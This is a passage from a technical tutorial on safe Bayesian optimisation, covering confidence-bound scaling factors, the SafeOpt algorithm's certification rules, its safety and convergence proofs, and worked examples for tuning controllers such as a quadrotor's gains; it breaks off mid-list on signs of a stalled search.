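The determinant form depends on the settings the search has tried, while γ is calculated for the most informative settings possible. With k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01, ten trials at one setting give ½ ln det(I + K/λ) = 3.5. Ten trials at settings so far apart that their kernel values are practically zero give 23.1. If the domain has room for ten such settings, γ₁₀ is 23.1 whichever settings the search tries. With B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ten trials at one setting give β = 6.0 in the determinant form and 9.6 in the form with γ.

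Finding γ exactly is also computationally hard. Srinivas and colleagues approximate it with a greedy procedure that always adds the setting with the largest posterior standard deviation. The procedure needs no trials, because the posterior variance does not depend on the scores. Its result is guaranteed to be at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the true γ. A valid confidence bound needs an upper limit on γ, so the greedy result must be divided by 0.63.

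Srinivas and colleagues also bounded how fast γ_t grows with the number of trials t. In d dimensions, it grows at most on the order of (ln t)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel, and t^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))) ln t for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν > 1. For the quadrotor's two gains and smoothness 3/2, the Matérn rate is t^(2/3) ln t. These rates are useful in proofs that a search will finish, but they leave out constant factors, so an engineer cannot substitute them into β_t and keep a guarantee.

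The determinant is much easier to obtain. Its logarithm is a running sum:

ln det(I + K_t/λ) = Σ_{s=1}^{t} ln(1 + σ²_{s−1}(x_s)/λ)

After each trial, the program adds one term that depends on how uncertain the prediction for that setting was beforehand, so repeating a familiar setting adds almost nothing.

### A bound from one observation

Take the earlier example in which a single trial at x₁ returned y = 1, with k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.01. Let the noise be R-sub-Gaussian with R = 0.1, and let B = 2 and δ = 0.01. The matrix K is the number 1, so det(I + K/λ) = 101, and

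β = 2 + √(ln 101 + 2 ln 100) = 2 + √13.8 = 5.7

At x₁ the mean is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.0995, which gives a lower bound of 0.42. At a setting x′ whose kernel value with x₁ is 0.99, the mean is 0.98 but the standard deviation is 0.172. The lower bound there is −0.004, so it does not certify x′ for a floor of 0. For a squared exponential kernel, x′ is only 0.14 lengthscales from x₁.

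Fiedler and colleagues print the formula without the square root on the determinant, though a later line in their paper includes it. Without the square root, the bounds are still valid but wider, with β = 6.3 and lower bounds of 0.36 at x₁ and −0.10 at x′.

With β = 2, the lower bound at x′ would be 0.64, well above the floor. This is why most implementations use a constant such as 2, but the proof then no longer applies, and the algorithm can run unsafe trials.

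The bound is wide partly because it also covers future trials. If this were the only trial, it would be enough to limit one noise value, |ε₁|, which is at most 0.33 with probability 99 per cent. Combining this limit with the exact expression for the bias gives lower bounds of 0.65 at x₁ and 0.38 at x′. The rest of the extra width comes from the inequalities in the derivation. At x₁, for example, a function of norm 2 can cause a bias of at most 0.02, whereas the term Bσ(x₁) allows 0.20.

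The tightness of a bound depends on the posterior standard deviation as well as β. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem sets λ = 1.02 for a planned run of 100 trials. For the same observation, β is then only 2.3, but this λ corresponds to a very noisy reading. At x₁ the mean drops to 0.50 and the standard deviation rises to 0.71, so the lower bound is −1.17, which is too low to certify x₁ even though it had just scored 1.

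### Bounds for several constraints

A system with several constraints needs valid bounds on all of them at once. Berkenkamp and colleagues apply Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem to the surrogate function that combines the objective with the q constraints. If B limits the norm of this combined function, their factor is

β_t = B + 4R √(γ_{(q+1)(t−1)} + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The subscript of γ counts all q + 1 readings from each trial. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula would have √2 in place of the 4, so the noise part is 2.8 times as large as theirs. This makes the bound more cautious, but it is still valid.

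Separate models have to split δ, but this raises β only slightly, since β depends on δ only through a logarithm. In the one-observation example, giving each of two functions a failure probability of 0.005 raises β from 5.7 to 5.9. With ten functions at 0.001 each, β would be 6.3.

If the kernels are independent, splitting δ between separate models is the better choice here. Suppose f and g each have norm 2 and one trial measures both. The combined function has norm √8 ≈ 2.8, and the determinant is 101². The determinant form gives a joint factor of 7.1, compared with 5.9 for separate models. Separate models also let each function have its own B and R. A joint model can still be worthwhile if the functions are strongly related.

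Only the bounds on the constraints affect safety. If the bound on the objective fails, the search may settle on a poor setting, but it will not violate a constraint. An engineer who wants to guarantee only safety could therefore divide δ among the constraints and leave out the objective, unless the objective also has a floor.

### Noise that R describes badly

The constant R reflects the most extreme errors the noise can produce, and it can be much larger than the standard deviation. Suppose a sensor is exact in 99 per cent of trials and otherwise reads 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, but the smallest R that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.31. An engineer who used the standard deviation as R would make the noise part of β about a third of its correct size.

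*A Vector Bernstein Inequality for Self-Normalized Martingales* (2024) identifies the main weakness of Abbasi-Yadkori's otherwise nearly optimal bound as this dependence on R rather than on the actual variance. Two later papers address this weakness for infinite-dimensional spaces such as an RKHS. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) proves a bound that uses a running upper limit on the variance, and this limit may depend on the data. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) covers some noise with heavier than sub-Gaussian tails, and for bounded noise it gives bounds that adapt to an unknown variance.

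Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, take a different approach and let a computer sample the noise. Their method suits noise with heavy tails, such as network delays, and noise whose size depends on the setting. Before using the bound at trial t, the program does the following:

1. It sets a confidence level κ_t = 6κ/(π²t²), so that the levels for all trials add up to κ.
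2. It finds the smallest number of samples m for which (1 − ν)^m ≤ κ_t. (This is the rule for a single function. Several functions need more samples.)
3. It draws m artificial noise values, called *scenarios*, from the noise model and takes the largest absolute value as the noise limit ε̄_t.

With their values ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the first trial needs 71 scenarios and the 200th needs 171. The scaling factor after t trials is then

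β = B + √(ρ/λ) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄_t²)

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹, which is always below 1. The bias part is the same as before. The sampled limits replace the martingale argument for N.

This replacement can make the bound wider, because the formula allows for all the errors being large and in the same direction, and ignores the tendency of independent errors to cancel. Suppose an engineer measures one setting 100 times with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1, using λ = 0.01 and B = 2. The posterior standard deviation falls to 0.01, but the scenario form's β grows to about 30, so the bound extends about 0.3 either side of the mean. The determinant form gives β = 6.3 and a bound of 0.06 either side. Further repetition would hardly narrow the scenario bound, since its β grows roughly as √t while the standard deviation shrinks as 1/√t. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge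 that they have not proved a limit on the growth of β, which they would need in order to prove that the search always finishes.

With confidence 1 − κ over the sampled scenarios, the noise in each trial exceeds its limit with probability at most ν. This bound applies to each trial separately, so ν = 0.1 does not imply a 90 per cent chance that all 200 limits hold. For a 99 per cent chance over 200 trials, an engineer could set ν = 0.01/200 = 0.00005. The last trial would then need about 360,000 scenarios, which are still easy to generate if the noise follows a standard distribution.

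The method still assumes a known norm for every function. It also replaces the constant R with a stronger requirement, a noise distribution that can be sampled. If the real noise has heavier tails than the model, the sampled limits will be too low. For noise known only to be R-sub-Gaussian, Tokmak and colleagues suggest sampling from a normal distribution with standard deviation R as a practical substitute.

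They tested the method on random functions with norm 1. With uniform noise between −0.001 and 0.001, it performed about as well as a standard safe search with R = 0.001. They then used heavy-tailed noise, a Student's t variable with ten degrees of freedom multiplied by |x|/5. Their method explored cautiously and stayed safe, while the standard search tried unsafe settings. However, they had given the standard search R = 0.00001, and at x = 0.5 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.11, some 11,000 times as large. The comparison therefore shows the danger of a badly wrong R, but not how a standard search with a sensible R would perform under heavy-tailed noise.

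In a third test, the algorithm tuned two parameters of a controller for a simulated Franka Emika robot arm. The score rewarded reaching a target quickly with small control inputs, and the constraint required the distance to the target to shrink sufficiently. None of the 200 trials violated the constraint, and the best score found increased during the trials. The noise was normally distributed, so this experiment did not test the method's main advantage. Tokmak and colleagues again used a norm of 1, which was correct by construction for the random functions but an assumption for the robot.

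## Certifying settings and choosing the next trial

SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, uses the lower confidence bounds to decide which settings are safe to try and the upper bounds to decide which of those are worth a trial. It works on a finite set D of settings, such as the quadrotor's grid of 10,000 pairs of gains. Before the first trial, the engineer supplies a kernel, a rule for β_t, a Lipschitz constant L, a floor h and a seed set S₀.

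### The steps of one trial

At trial t, the algorithm does the following:

1. *Intersect the bounds.* It calculates the GP interval μ_{t−1}(x) ± β_t σ_{t−1}(x) at every setting and keeps the part that overlaps with the interval from the previous trial. From here on, l_t(x) and u_t(x) are the ends of what remains.
2. *Enlarge the safe set.* A new setting x′ joins S_t if some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.
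3. *Find the potential maximisers.* These are the settings in S_t whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound in S_t.
4. *Find the expanders.* A setting x in S_t is an expander if u_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside S_t.
5. *Choose.* Among the potential maximisers and expanders, it tries the setting with the widest interval, u_t(x) − l_t(x).
6. *Update.* It adds the noisy score to the data and recalculates the GP.

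Each seed starts with the interval from h to infinity, and every other setting starts with the whole real line. A seed's lower bound therefore never drops below the floor, whatever the first scores are.

Taking the intersection in step 1 keeps settings certified when a GP's lower bound falls between trials, which can happen when β_t grows or a low score nearby pulls the mean down. Suppose h = 0, L = 2, and the interval at some setting moves from [0.5, 0.9] to [0.38, 0.78]. A lower bound of 0.5 certifies settings up to 0.25 away, but a lower bound of 0.38 certifies them only up to 0.19 away. The intersection is [0.5, 0.78], which keeps the lower bound at 0.5, so no setting loses its certificate. If all the intervals contain the true value, their intersection does too, so the failure probability stays the same.

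However, a lower bound that is set too high stays too high for the rest of the run. Sometimes the mistake can be detected because the old and new intervals do not overlap. If they are [0.5, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.45], for example, at least one must be wrong. SafeOpt's pseudocode has no step for this case, but an engineer should probably stop the search and check the assumptions.

Steps 3 and 4 can use upper bounds because an optimistic guess there wastes a trial at worst, but step 2 has to use lower bounds because a mistake there can cause an unsafe trial.

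Sui and colleagues suggest stopping when the widest interval in step 5 is no wider than a chosen accuracy ε. The search then returns the certified setting with the highest lower bound.

### One round on eleven settings

Suppose the settings are 0, 0.1, …, 1, with h = 0, L = 2 and the seed 0.5. The lower bound at the seed is initially 0, so no other setting can be certified and the first trial has to use the seed. If the interval at 0.5 is then [0.5, 0.9], the test 0.5 − 2d ≥ 0 holds for distances d up to 0.25, and the safe set grows to the five settings from 0.3 to 0.7.

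The table shows the intervals after a few more trials. The row for 0.8 gives its GP interval, although 0.8 was not in the safe set when the round began.

| Setting | Interval | Width | Certifies settings within | Potential maximiser | Expander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | [0.05, 0.35] | 0.30 | 0.025 | no | yes |
| 0.4 | [0.25, 0.70] | 0.45 | 0.125 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | [0.50, 0.90] | 0.40 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
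| 0.6 | [0.35, 0.85] | 0.50 | 0.175 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | [0.30, 0.70] | 0.40 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | [−0.20, 0.90] | 1.10 | – | yes | yes |

The setting 0.7 certifies 0.8, because 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.1. No setting certifies 0.2, because the highest value, which comes from the setting 0.5, is 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.1.

The setting 0.3 cannot be the best, because its upper bound is 0.35 and the largest lower bound is 0.5. It is still an expander, because if its true value is close to 0.35, further trials there could raise its lower bound to 0.2, which is enough to certify the setting 0.2.

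SafeOpt now tries 0.8, which has by far the widest interval. The GP's lower bound at 0.8 is below the floor, so the GP alone would not have certified it. But f(0.7) is at least 0.3, and with L = 2 the function can fall by at most 0.2 between 0.7 and 0.8, so f(0.8) is at least 0.1. SafeOpt uses this argument only to certify 0.8 and doesn't raise the lower bound of its interval. Raising it would have narrowed the interval to [0.1, 0.9], which would still have been the widest.

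If the score shrinks the interval at 0.8 to [0.25, 0.6], that setting certifies 0.9. If the interval shrinks to [0.05, 0.3] instead, 0.8 is no longer a potential maximiser, but it remains an expander because its value could still be high enough to certify 0.9.

### Why the search tries settings that cannot be the best

A simpler rule would apply GP-UCB within the safe set and always try the certified setting with the highest upper bound. In the example, this rule would never return to 0.3. As long as the bounds are valid, the upper bound at 0.5 cannot fall below 0.5, so 0.5 would always look better than 0.3. The search could therefore miss a better setting at 0.1, unless trials at other settings happened to certify 0.2.

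Sui and colleagues tested this rule under the name Safe-UCB. They drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50 × 50 grid and ran Safe-UCB and SafeOpt for 100 trials from each of 100 random safe seeds per function. On average, SafeOpt ended closer to the best value a safe search could reach. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not explore settings at the edge of the safe set whose values were only slightly above the floor. On the recorded film ratings and muscle responses, the two algorithms performed much more similarly. The benefit of expanders probably depends on whether a stretch of poor settings separates the seed from the good ones.

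The opposite extreme is to try the setting with the widest interval anywhere in the safe set, similar to what Schreiter and colleagues did to learn a model. This is just as safe, but it uses trials on settings that can neither be the best nor certify anything new. The published pseudocode for SafeOpt-MC, the version for several constraints, has a misprint with the same effect. It counts a setting as an expander if it could certify *at least* zero new settings, which is true of every setting. The formula in the text correctly requires more than zero.

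### Changes for several constraints

In SafeOpt-MC, Berkenkamp and colleagues keep a separate interval for the objective and for each constraint function g_i. A setting x′ joins the safe set if, for every constraint i, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies

l_t^i(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0

where l_t^i is the lower bound on g_i. The certifying setting x may differ from one constraint to the next. Suppose L = 2 and the search wants to certify 0.6, which requires a lower bound of at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. At 0.5 the lower bounds are 0.3 for g₁ and 0.1 for g₂, and at 0.7 they are the other way round. Neither neighbour certifies 0.6 alone, but 0.5 vouches for g₁ and 0.7 for g₂, so 0.6 is safe. Each constraint can also have its own Lipschitz constant.

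The potential maximisers depend only on the objective's bounds. The test for expanders is deliberately loose, as x qualifies if its upper bound for just *one* constraint would certify some setting outside the safe set. Requiring x to certify all the constraints at once would miss pairs like 0.5 and 0.7 above.

The generous test lets in some useless candidates. Suppose 0.9 is outside the safe set only because g₂ is not yet certified there, and the bounds at 0.8 already certify g₁ at 0.9. Then 0.8 counts as an expander because it passes the test for g₁, even if no result at 0.8 could certify g₂ at 0.9. This wastes trials but does not affect safety.

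The algorithm then takes the setting with the widest interval for any function, including the objective. This makes the choice depend on units. Suppose the objective has a prior standard deviation of 10 and a constraint has one of 0.25. The algorithm would choose a setting with an objective interval of width 4 over one with a constraint interval of width 0.5, although the constraint is much more uncertain relative to its scale. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggest rescaling the data or the widths. Dividing each width by the function's prior standard deviation gives 0.4 for the objective and 2 for the constraint, so the algorithm would choose the setting with the uncertain constraint.

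The paper's definition gives the seeds a starting interval from zero to infinity for every function, including the objective, but in an implementation only the constraints should start this way. If the objective is negative, such as minus the tracking error, its first narrow interval would not overlap with its starting one.

### Why every certified setting is safe

In the safety proof, let E be the event that every lower bound is valid, meaning that l_t^i(x) ≤ g_i(x) for all constraints i, all settings x and all trials t. The proof uses the norm bound B and the noise assumption only to show that, with a suitable β_t, E has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the argument assumes that E has occurred and involves no probability.

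The proof is by induction on the trial number. At the start, every setting in S₀ is safe because the engineer knew that it was. Now suppose that every setting in S_{t−1} is safe, and take any x′ in S_t. If x′ was already in S_{t−1}, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, for each constraint i, step 2 found a certifying setting x, and

- 0 ≤ l_t^i(x) − L·d(x, x′), by the test in step 2
- ≤ g_i(x) − L·d(x, x′), because the lower bound is valid
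- ≤ g_i(x′), because g_i changes by at most L per unit of distance.

So x′ satisfies every constraint. The algorithm tries only settings in S_t, and hence every trial is safe.

The safety proof doesn't use steps 3 to 5, so the guarantee still holds if an engineer tries any other certified setting instead of the algorithm's choice, or stops early because the results look good enough. The safety proof doesn't use the upper bounds or the finite grid either, though the finite grid is needed to prove that the search finishes.

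The inequalities for a new setting also need only a valid lower bound at x that is high enough, and do not use the fact that x is safe. Restricting x to the safe set instead keeps the search within the settings reachable from the seeds, and the convergence proof relies on that.

### Three rules for certifying a setting

The Lipschitz step in SafeOpt is one of three rules in use. For a single floor, they compare as follows:

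| Rule | Test for a new setting x′ | Needed besides a valid β_t and safe seeds | Proved limit on the number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz step | l_t(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some certified x | a correct L | grows with the number of settings reachable from the seeds |
| GP bound alone | l_t(x′) ≥ h | nothing | none |
| Either | at least one of the two tests | a correct L | grows with the size of the whole grid |

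The middle rule is the common version in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues adopted it for the quadrotor in 2015 because a Lipschitz constant is one more number to tune, and later noted that the kernel already expresses how smooth the function is. The safety proof is also shorter, since h ≤ l_t(x′) ≤ f(x′) whenever the bound is valid. It doesn't use the Lipschitz inequality, so there is no risk of choosing L too small.

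Unlike SafeOpt, this version also uses the current GP interval without intersecting it with earlier ones, so a setting can lose its certificate. In the 2015 form, this can happen even to the seed. With a floor of 0, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 2, a first score of 0.15 gives the seed a lower bound of −0.05, which is below the floor, so no certified setting remains to try. The 2016 paper prevents this by always keeping S₀ in the safe set.

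Finding expanders also takes more computation without L. For each candidate x, the program adds a hypothetical noiseless observation of the upper bound u_t(x), recalculates the GP and checks whether any new setting passes the test. Doing this for every certified setting is slow, but only the most uncertain expander matters, so the program can test candidates in order of decreasing interval width and stop at the first expander it finds.

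The GP-only rule loses the proof that the search keeps expanding the safe set. Under the Lipschitz rule, once the search has narrowed the interval at x to a width of ε, l_t(x) is at least f(x) − ε. Any x′ for which f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h therefore passes the test, so the safe set must grow until it contains every such x′. Under the GP-only rule, a narrow interval at x does not guarantee a high lower bound at x′.

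On the eleven-point grid, this can stop the search. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential with variance 1 and lengthscale 0.2, β = 2, and repeated trials have established that f(0.5) is exactly 0.5. At 0.6 the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the lower bound is −0.50. The GP-only rule certifies only settings within 0.049 of the seed, but the nearest neighbour is 0.1 away. More trials at 0.5 cannot help, because f(0.5) is already known exactly. With L = 2, knowing f(0.5) is enough to certify every setting within 0.25 of the seed.

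This comparison favours the Lipschitz step because it assumes extra information, L = 2. If the engineer knew only that the norm is at most 2, the implied Lipschitz constant would be B/ℓ = 10 and the step would reach 0.05, almost exactly as far as the GP-only rule. The GP can also combine evidence from several settings, whereas the Lipschitz step uses one at a time. If f is exactly 0.5 at both 0.4 and 0.6, the GP's lower bound at 0.5 is 0.20, which certifies that setting, but the step with L = 10 cannot reach it from either side. The Lipschitz step is therefore useful mainly when L comes from separate knowledge of the system. The GP-only rule needs a grid whose spacing is small compared with the lengthscale.

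Sui and colleagues proposed the "either" rule as a more aggressive option that is less sensitive to L. It is less sensitive only when L is too large, because the GP test can then certify settings that the Lipschitz step does not. If L is too small, the rule still accepts every setting that the faulty Lipschitz step certifies. The argument that the safe set must grow still holds, but the certified set can extend beyond the settings that Lipschitz steps could reach from the seeds. The limit on the number of trials must therefore allow for every setting in D.

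All three rules depend on β_t because each starts from a GP lower bound. A separate approach certifies settings without the GP, using only L and a noise limit, and avoids the norm bound.

### What the probability 1 − δ covers

The guarantee can be written in one line. With probability at least 1 − δ,

g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every trial t ≥ 1, every setting x in S_t and every constraint i

The guarantee limits the probability of any unsafe trial in a whole run to δ. With δ = 0.05, at least 95 per cent of complete runs contain no unsafe trial, whether a run has 30 trials or 3,000. A 5 per cent risk per trial, by contrast, could mean one or two crashes in a search of 30 flights. The guarantee also covers certified settings that the search never tried, so an engineer may use the final safe set as a list of permitted settings.

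In the remaining runs, at most 5 per cent of the total, the guarantee does not limit the number of unsafe trials. A single lower bound that is far too high can certify a whole region, which the search may then visit repeatedly.

The guarantee also applies to one run on one system. A company that tunes 100 drones with δ = 0.05 should expect up to five of the searches to fail. To keep the risk of any failure across the fleet to 5 per cent, it can set δ = 0.0005 for each drone. In the earlier example with one observation, dividing δ by 100 raises β only from 5.7 to 6.8.

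None of these percentages includes the chance that B, R, L or the seed set was wrong, because the theorem assumes they are correct.

### What a constant β does to the guarantee

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations of SafeOpt-type algorithms replaced the proven β_t with a heuristic, usually a constant such as 2. The Python library SafeOpt uses β = 2 by default and certifies settings using only the GP bound unless the user supplies a Lipschitz constant.

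According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, using a constant multiplier on the standard deviation roughly corresponds to limiting the failure probability per trial instead of over the whole run. This is right if f is a random draw from the GP and the noise matches the model. The value at the next setting then has a 2.3 per cent chance of lying more than two posterior standard deviations below its mean, which is the largest possible chance that any one trial is unsafe under the GP-only rule. Over 30 trials these chances add up to as much as 68 per cent, although the real risk is lower if most trials are at settings well above the floor.

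SafeOpt's theorem covers a fixed function, and in that case β = 2 does not even give a limit per trial. If the norm of f is 10, the bias alone can reach 10 posterior standard deviations. With λ = R² and δ = 0.05, the determinant form of β_t is at least B + 2.4, so it exceeds 2 for any B. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2 on a function from the correct RKHS, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

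The constant is a problem only because of its size. An engineer who plans exactly T trials can calculate Chowdhury and Gopalan's β_T, the value for the last trial, and use it throughout. Since their β_t never decreases with t, the bounds are then valid at every trial, though wider than necessary at the start.

Under the Bayesian assumption, much smaller constants are enough to protect only the settings actually tried. For 30 trials with the GP-only rule, β = 2.94 keeps the summed risk at 5 per cent. This may help explain why searches with β between 2 and 4 have often gone well on real machines. However, the calculation holds only if f behaves like a typical draw from the chosen GP, and it does not cover an engineer's later use of certified settings that were never tried in the search.

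## What the search will find and how many trials it needs

A search that only repeated its seed setting would meet the safety guarantee but never improve anything. SafeOpt therefore has a second guarantee. Sui and colleagues proved that the setting it recommends at the end is almost as good as the best one that a safe search can reach from its seeds. The best reachable setting may still be far worse than the best setting overall.

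### Two hills and a valley

Suppose the true scores on a grid of eleven settings are as follows, with h = 0 and L = 2:

| Setting | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The scores form two safe hills, and the only unsafe setting, 0.5, lies in the valley between them. The search starts from the seed 0.2, at the top of the lower hill. Even if trials returned exact values, the score there would certify as safe only the settings within 0.25 of the seed, from 0 to 0.4. The score of 0.1 at the setting 0.4 certifies no new settings, because it covers only those within 0.05. The search ends on the lower hill with a score of 0.5 and never finds the score of 0.8 at the far end.

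The search cannot cross the valley in a Lipschitz step, because a score that certifies a setting at distance d as safe also certifies every setting within d, and the settings in the valley are unsafe. With two or more parameters, the search may be able to go round an unsafe region if a chain of safe settings connects the hills.

Any other method would face the same obstacle. A second function could have the same scores from 0 to 0.5 but stay below the floor from there on. Trials on the lower hill would produce the same data for both functions. If a method crosses the valley in more than a fraction δ of its runs on the first function, it will therefore do the same on the second, where crossing means an unsafe trial. So a method that is guaranteed to be safe on both functions cannot also be guaranteed to find the best setting of the first.

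This argument works only if both functions satisfy the method's assumptions, which depends on the kernel. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, point out that the RKHS of a Matérn kernel contains bumps that are exactly zero outside a small region. A function can therefore be zero at every certified setting and have a positive or negative bump elsewhere, and no number of trials at the certified settings would show which. With a polynomial kernel, accurate trials in a small region determine the whole function, so a method could in principle certify the far hill without crossing the valley. Losalka and Scarlett place the squared exponential kernel between these cases.

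Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a whole control policy from rewards, has the same limitation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves near-optimality only among policies connected to the initial ones by a continuous path within the safe set.

### The reachable set

Sui and colleagues define a fair benchmark by asking what a search could certify if it knew f to within an accuracy ε. For a set S of safe settings, the *one-step reachability operator* R_ε(S) contains S and every setting x′ for which some x in S satisfies

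f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

Applying the operator again adds the settings two steps away, and so on. On a finite grid, the set stops growing after a finite number of steps. The final set, the *closure* R̄_ε(S₀), is the *reachable set*. With several constraints, as in SafeOpt-MC, the operator adds a setting only if, for each g_i, some x in S passes the test with a floor of zero. This x can differ between constraints.

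In the example, the reachable set for ε = 0 consists of the settings from 0 to 0.4. For ε = 0.15, the seed certifies only settings within 0.175, and 0.4 is no longer in the set. In general, a search that estimates f only to within ε cannot expand from any setting whose score is less than ε above the floor. A wide range of settings with scores just above the floor can therefore keep the search from reaching better settings beyond it, even if every setting in the range is safe.

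The benchmark is f*_ε, the highest score in R̄_ε(S₀), which can be well below the true maximum. In Sui and colleagues' tests on random functions, GP-UCB on average beat even the best setting reachable with exact knowledge (ε = 0), because it found better settings outside the reachable set.

### The convergence theorem

Let x̂_t be the certified setting with the highest lower bound at trial t. Under the assumptions of the safety proof, and with prior variance at most 1, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ every trial is safe and

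f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*

Here t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ)

where β and γ take their values at trial t*, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of settings in the reachable set for ε = 0. In the version that Berkenkamp and colleagues proved for several constraints, γ counts all q + 1 readings from each trial.

The proof divides the run into stages, each lasting until the safe set changes. SafeOpt intersects each new interval with the previous ones, so within a stage upper bounds can only fall and lower bounds can only rise. The set of candidates (potential maximisers and expanders) can therefore only shrink. SafeOpt always tries the candidate with the widest interval, so the width of the chosen interval never increases during a stage.

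The next step limits how long these widths can stay large. An interval is at most 2β posterior standard deviations wide. The running sum for the determinant shows that the terms ln(1 + σ²_{s−1}(x_s)/λ) add up to at most 2γ. When the posterior variance is at most 1, it is no larger than its own term divided by ln(1 + 1/λ). The squared widths over the whole run therefore add up to at most

4β² · 2γ/ln(1 + 1/λ) = Cβ²γ

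After n trials in a stage, the latest width is the smallest of the n, so it is at most √(Cβ²γ/n). After N = Cβ²γ/ε² trials in one stage, no candidate has an interval wider than ε.

Now suppose the safe set still lacks some setting in R̄_ε(S₀). Then some uncertified x′ is one step from a certified x, meaning f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h. The upper bound at x is at least f(x), so x is an expander. Its interval is therefore no wider than ε, and its lower bound is high enough to certify x′, which would end the stage. Thus, within N trials, either the safe set grows or it already contains all of R̄_ε(S₀).

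The safe set cannot grow forever, because it stays within R̄₀(S₀) as long as the lower bounds are valid. Even if each stage adds only one setting, there are at most |R̄₀(S₀)| + 1 stages. Multiplying this number by N gives t*.

The best certified setting always counts as a potential maximiser, so when the search ends its interval is at most ε wide and its lower bound is within ε of its true score. The recommended setting has a lower bound at least as high, so its true score is at most ε below that of the best certified setting.

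### Three million trials

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so λ = 0.01, and that exact knowledge would make 50 settings reachable. Let ε = 0.1, and fix β at 6 and γ at 10 for illustration. Then C = 8/ln 101 ≈ 1.73, and

t* ≈ 1.73 × 51/0.01 × 36 × 10 ≈ 3.2 million

The quadrotor search used 30 flights.

Even this figure is an underestimate, because β and γ grow during a run. With the scaling factor from the 2015 SafeOpt paper, δ = 0.05 and γ still fixed at 10, t* is about nine trillion. On a finite grid, t* is still finite because γ grows only logarithmically in the long run.

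Most of these trials come from looseness in the proof. Losalka and Scarlett describe a much simpler procedure with a better guarantee. It tries each certified setting repeatedly until its average is accurate to within ε/2, uses the Lipschitz constant to certify new settings, and repeats the process with those. In the example, 61 trials per setting, or about 3,000 in total, are enough to make all 50 averages simultaneously accurate to within 0.05 with probability 95 per cent. That total is a thousandth of SafeOpt's bound. SafeOpt would probably need even fewer trials, because its GP shares information between neighbouring settings, but its proof accounts for this only through a smaller γ.

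Two steps in the proof are especially loose. The inequality that turns information gain into widths overstates the variance by a factor of up to 22 at settings where the estimate is already precise. The proof also allows a full N trials for every new setting, as if each stage started without data and certified only one neighbour. Together, these steps could account for a factor of about 1,100.

The bound is also misleading because it grows as the grid gets finer. Making the quadrotor's grid ten times finer in both gains would multiply the number of reachable settings, and t* for fixed β and γ, by about 100, although the drone would be no harder to tune. Losalka and Scarlett argue that a fine grid should not increase the number of trials like this, because an accurate result certifies a whole neighbourhood instead of a single grid point.

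The theorem implies that SafeOpt will not remain stuck short of the reachable optimum if the theorem's assumptions hold. For fixed β and γ, halving ε multiplies the bound t* by four. The bound does not help an engineer choose a budget. A search that stops after 30 trials may have found an excellent setting or a mediocre one, and the engineer cannot use t* to tell which.

### When to stop

The interval widths are much more informative than t*. SafeOpt stops once no candidate has an interval wider than ε, and then recommends x̂_t. Tokmak and colleagues use the same kind of rule in their variant.

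The argument behind the rule also applies to a search that ends early because time or money has run out. If the widest candidate interval is 0.3 and the bounds are valid, the recommended setting is within 0.3 of the best certified one. If repeating the Lipschitz step adds no more settings, the safe set also contains everything reachable with an accuracy of 0.3. An engineer can therefore read the accuracy of a run from its widest candidate interval. Under the GP-only rule, the guarantee about the best certified setting still holds, but the one about reachable settings does not.

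Small values of ε take many trials to reach. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and β = 6, narrowing the interval at a single setting to a width of 0.1 takes about 144 trials at that setting. With β = 2 it takes 16, but the accuracy is then only as trustworthy as that choice of β. At the quadrotor's noise level, spending all 30 flights on one pair of gains would have left an interval about 7 per cent as wide as the initial performance, even with β = 2. Searches on real machines therefore usually have to end because the trials run out, and it seems good practice to report the remaining width with the result.

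*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) adds a rule that stops the search when no candidates remain. Under SafeOpt's definitions, candidates should never run out, because the certified setting with the highest lower bound is always a potential maximiser. If they do, the intervals probably contradict one another.

### Signs of a stalled search

If the set of expanders is empty and the bounds and L are correct, the safe set contains all of R̄₀(S₀) and will never grow again. The remaining trials can only improve the choice among certified settings.

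This is the proper end of exploration if the safe set has reached the true limits of safety. If the safe set is still tiny, there are other likely causes:

- L is larger than necessary, so each step certifies too little.
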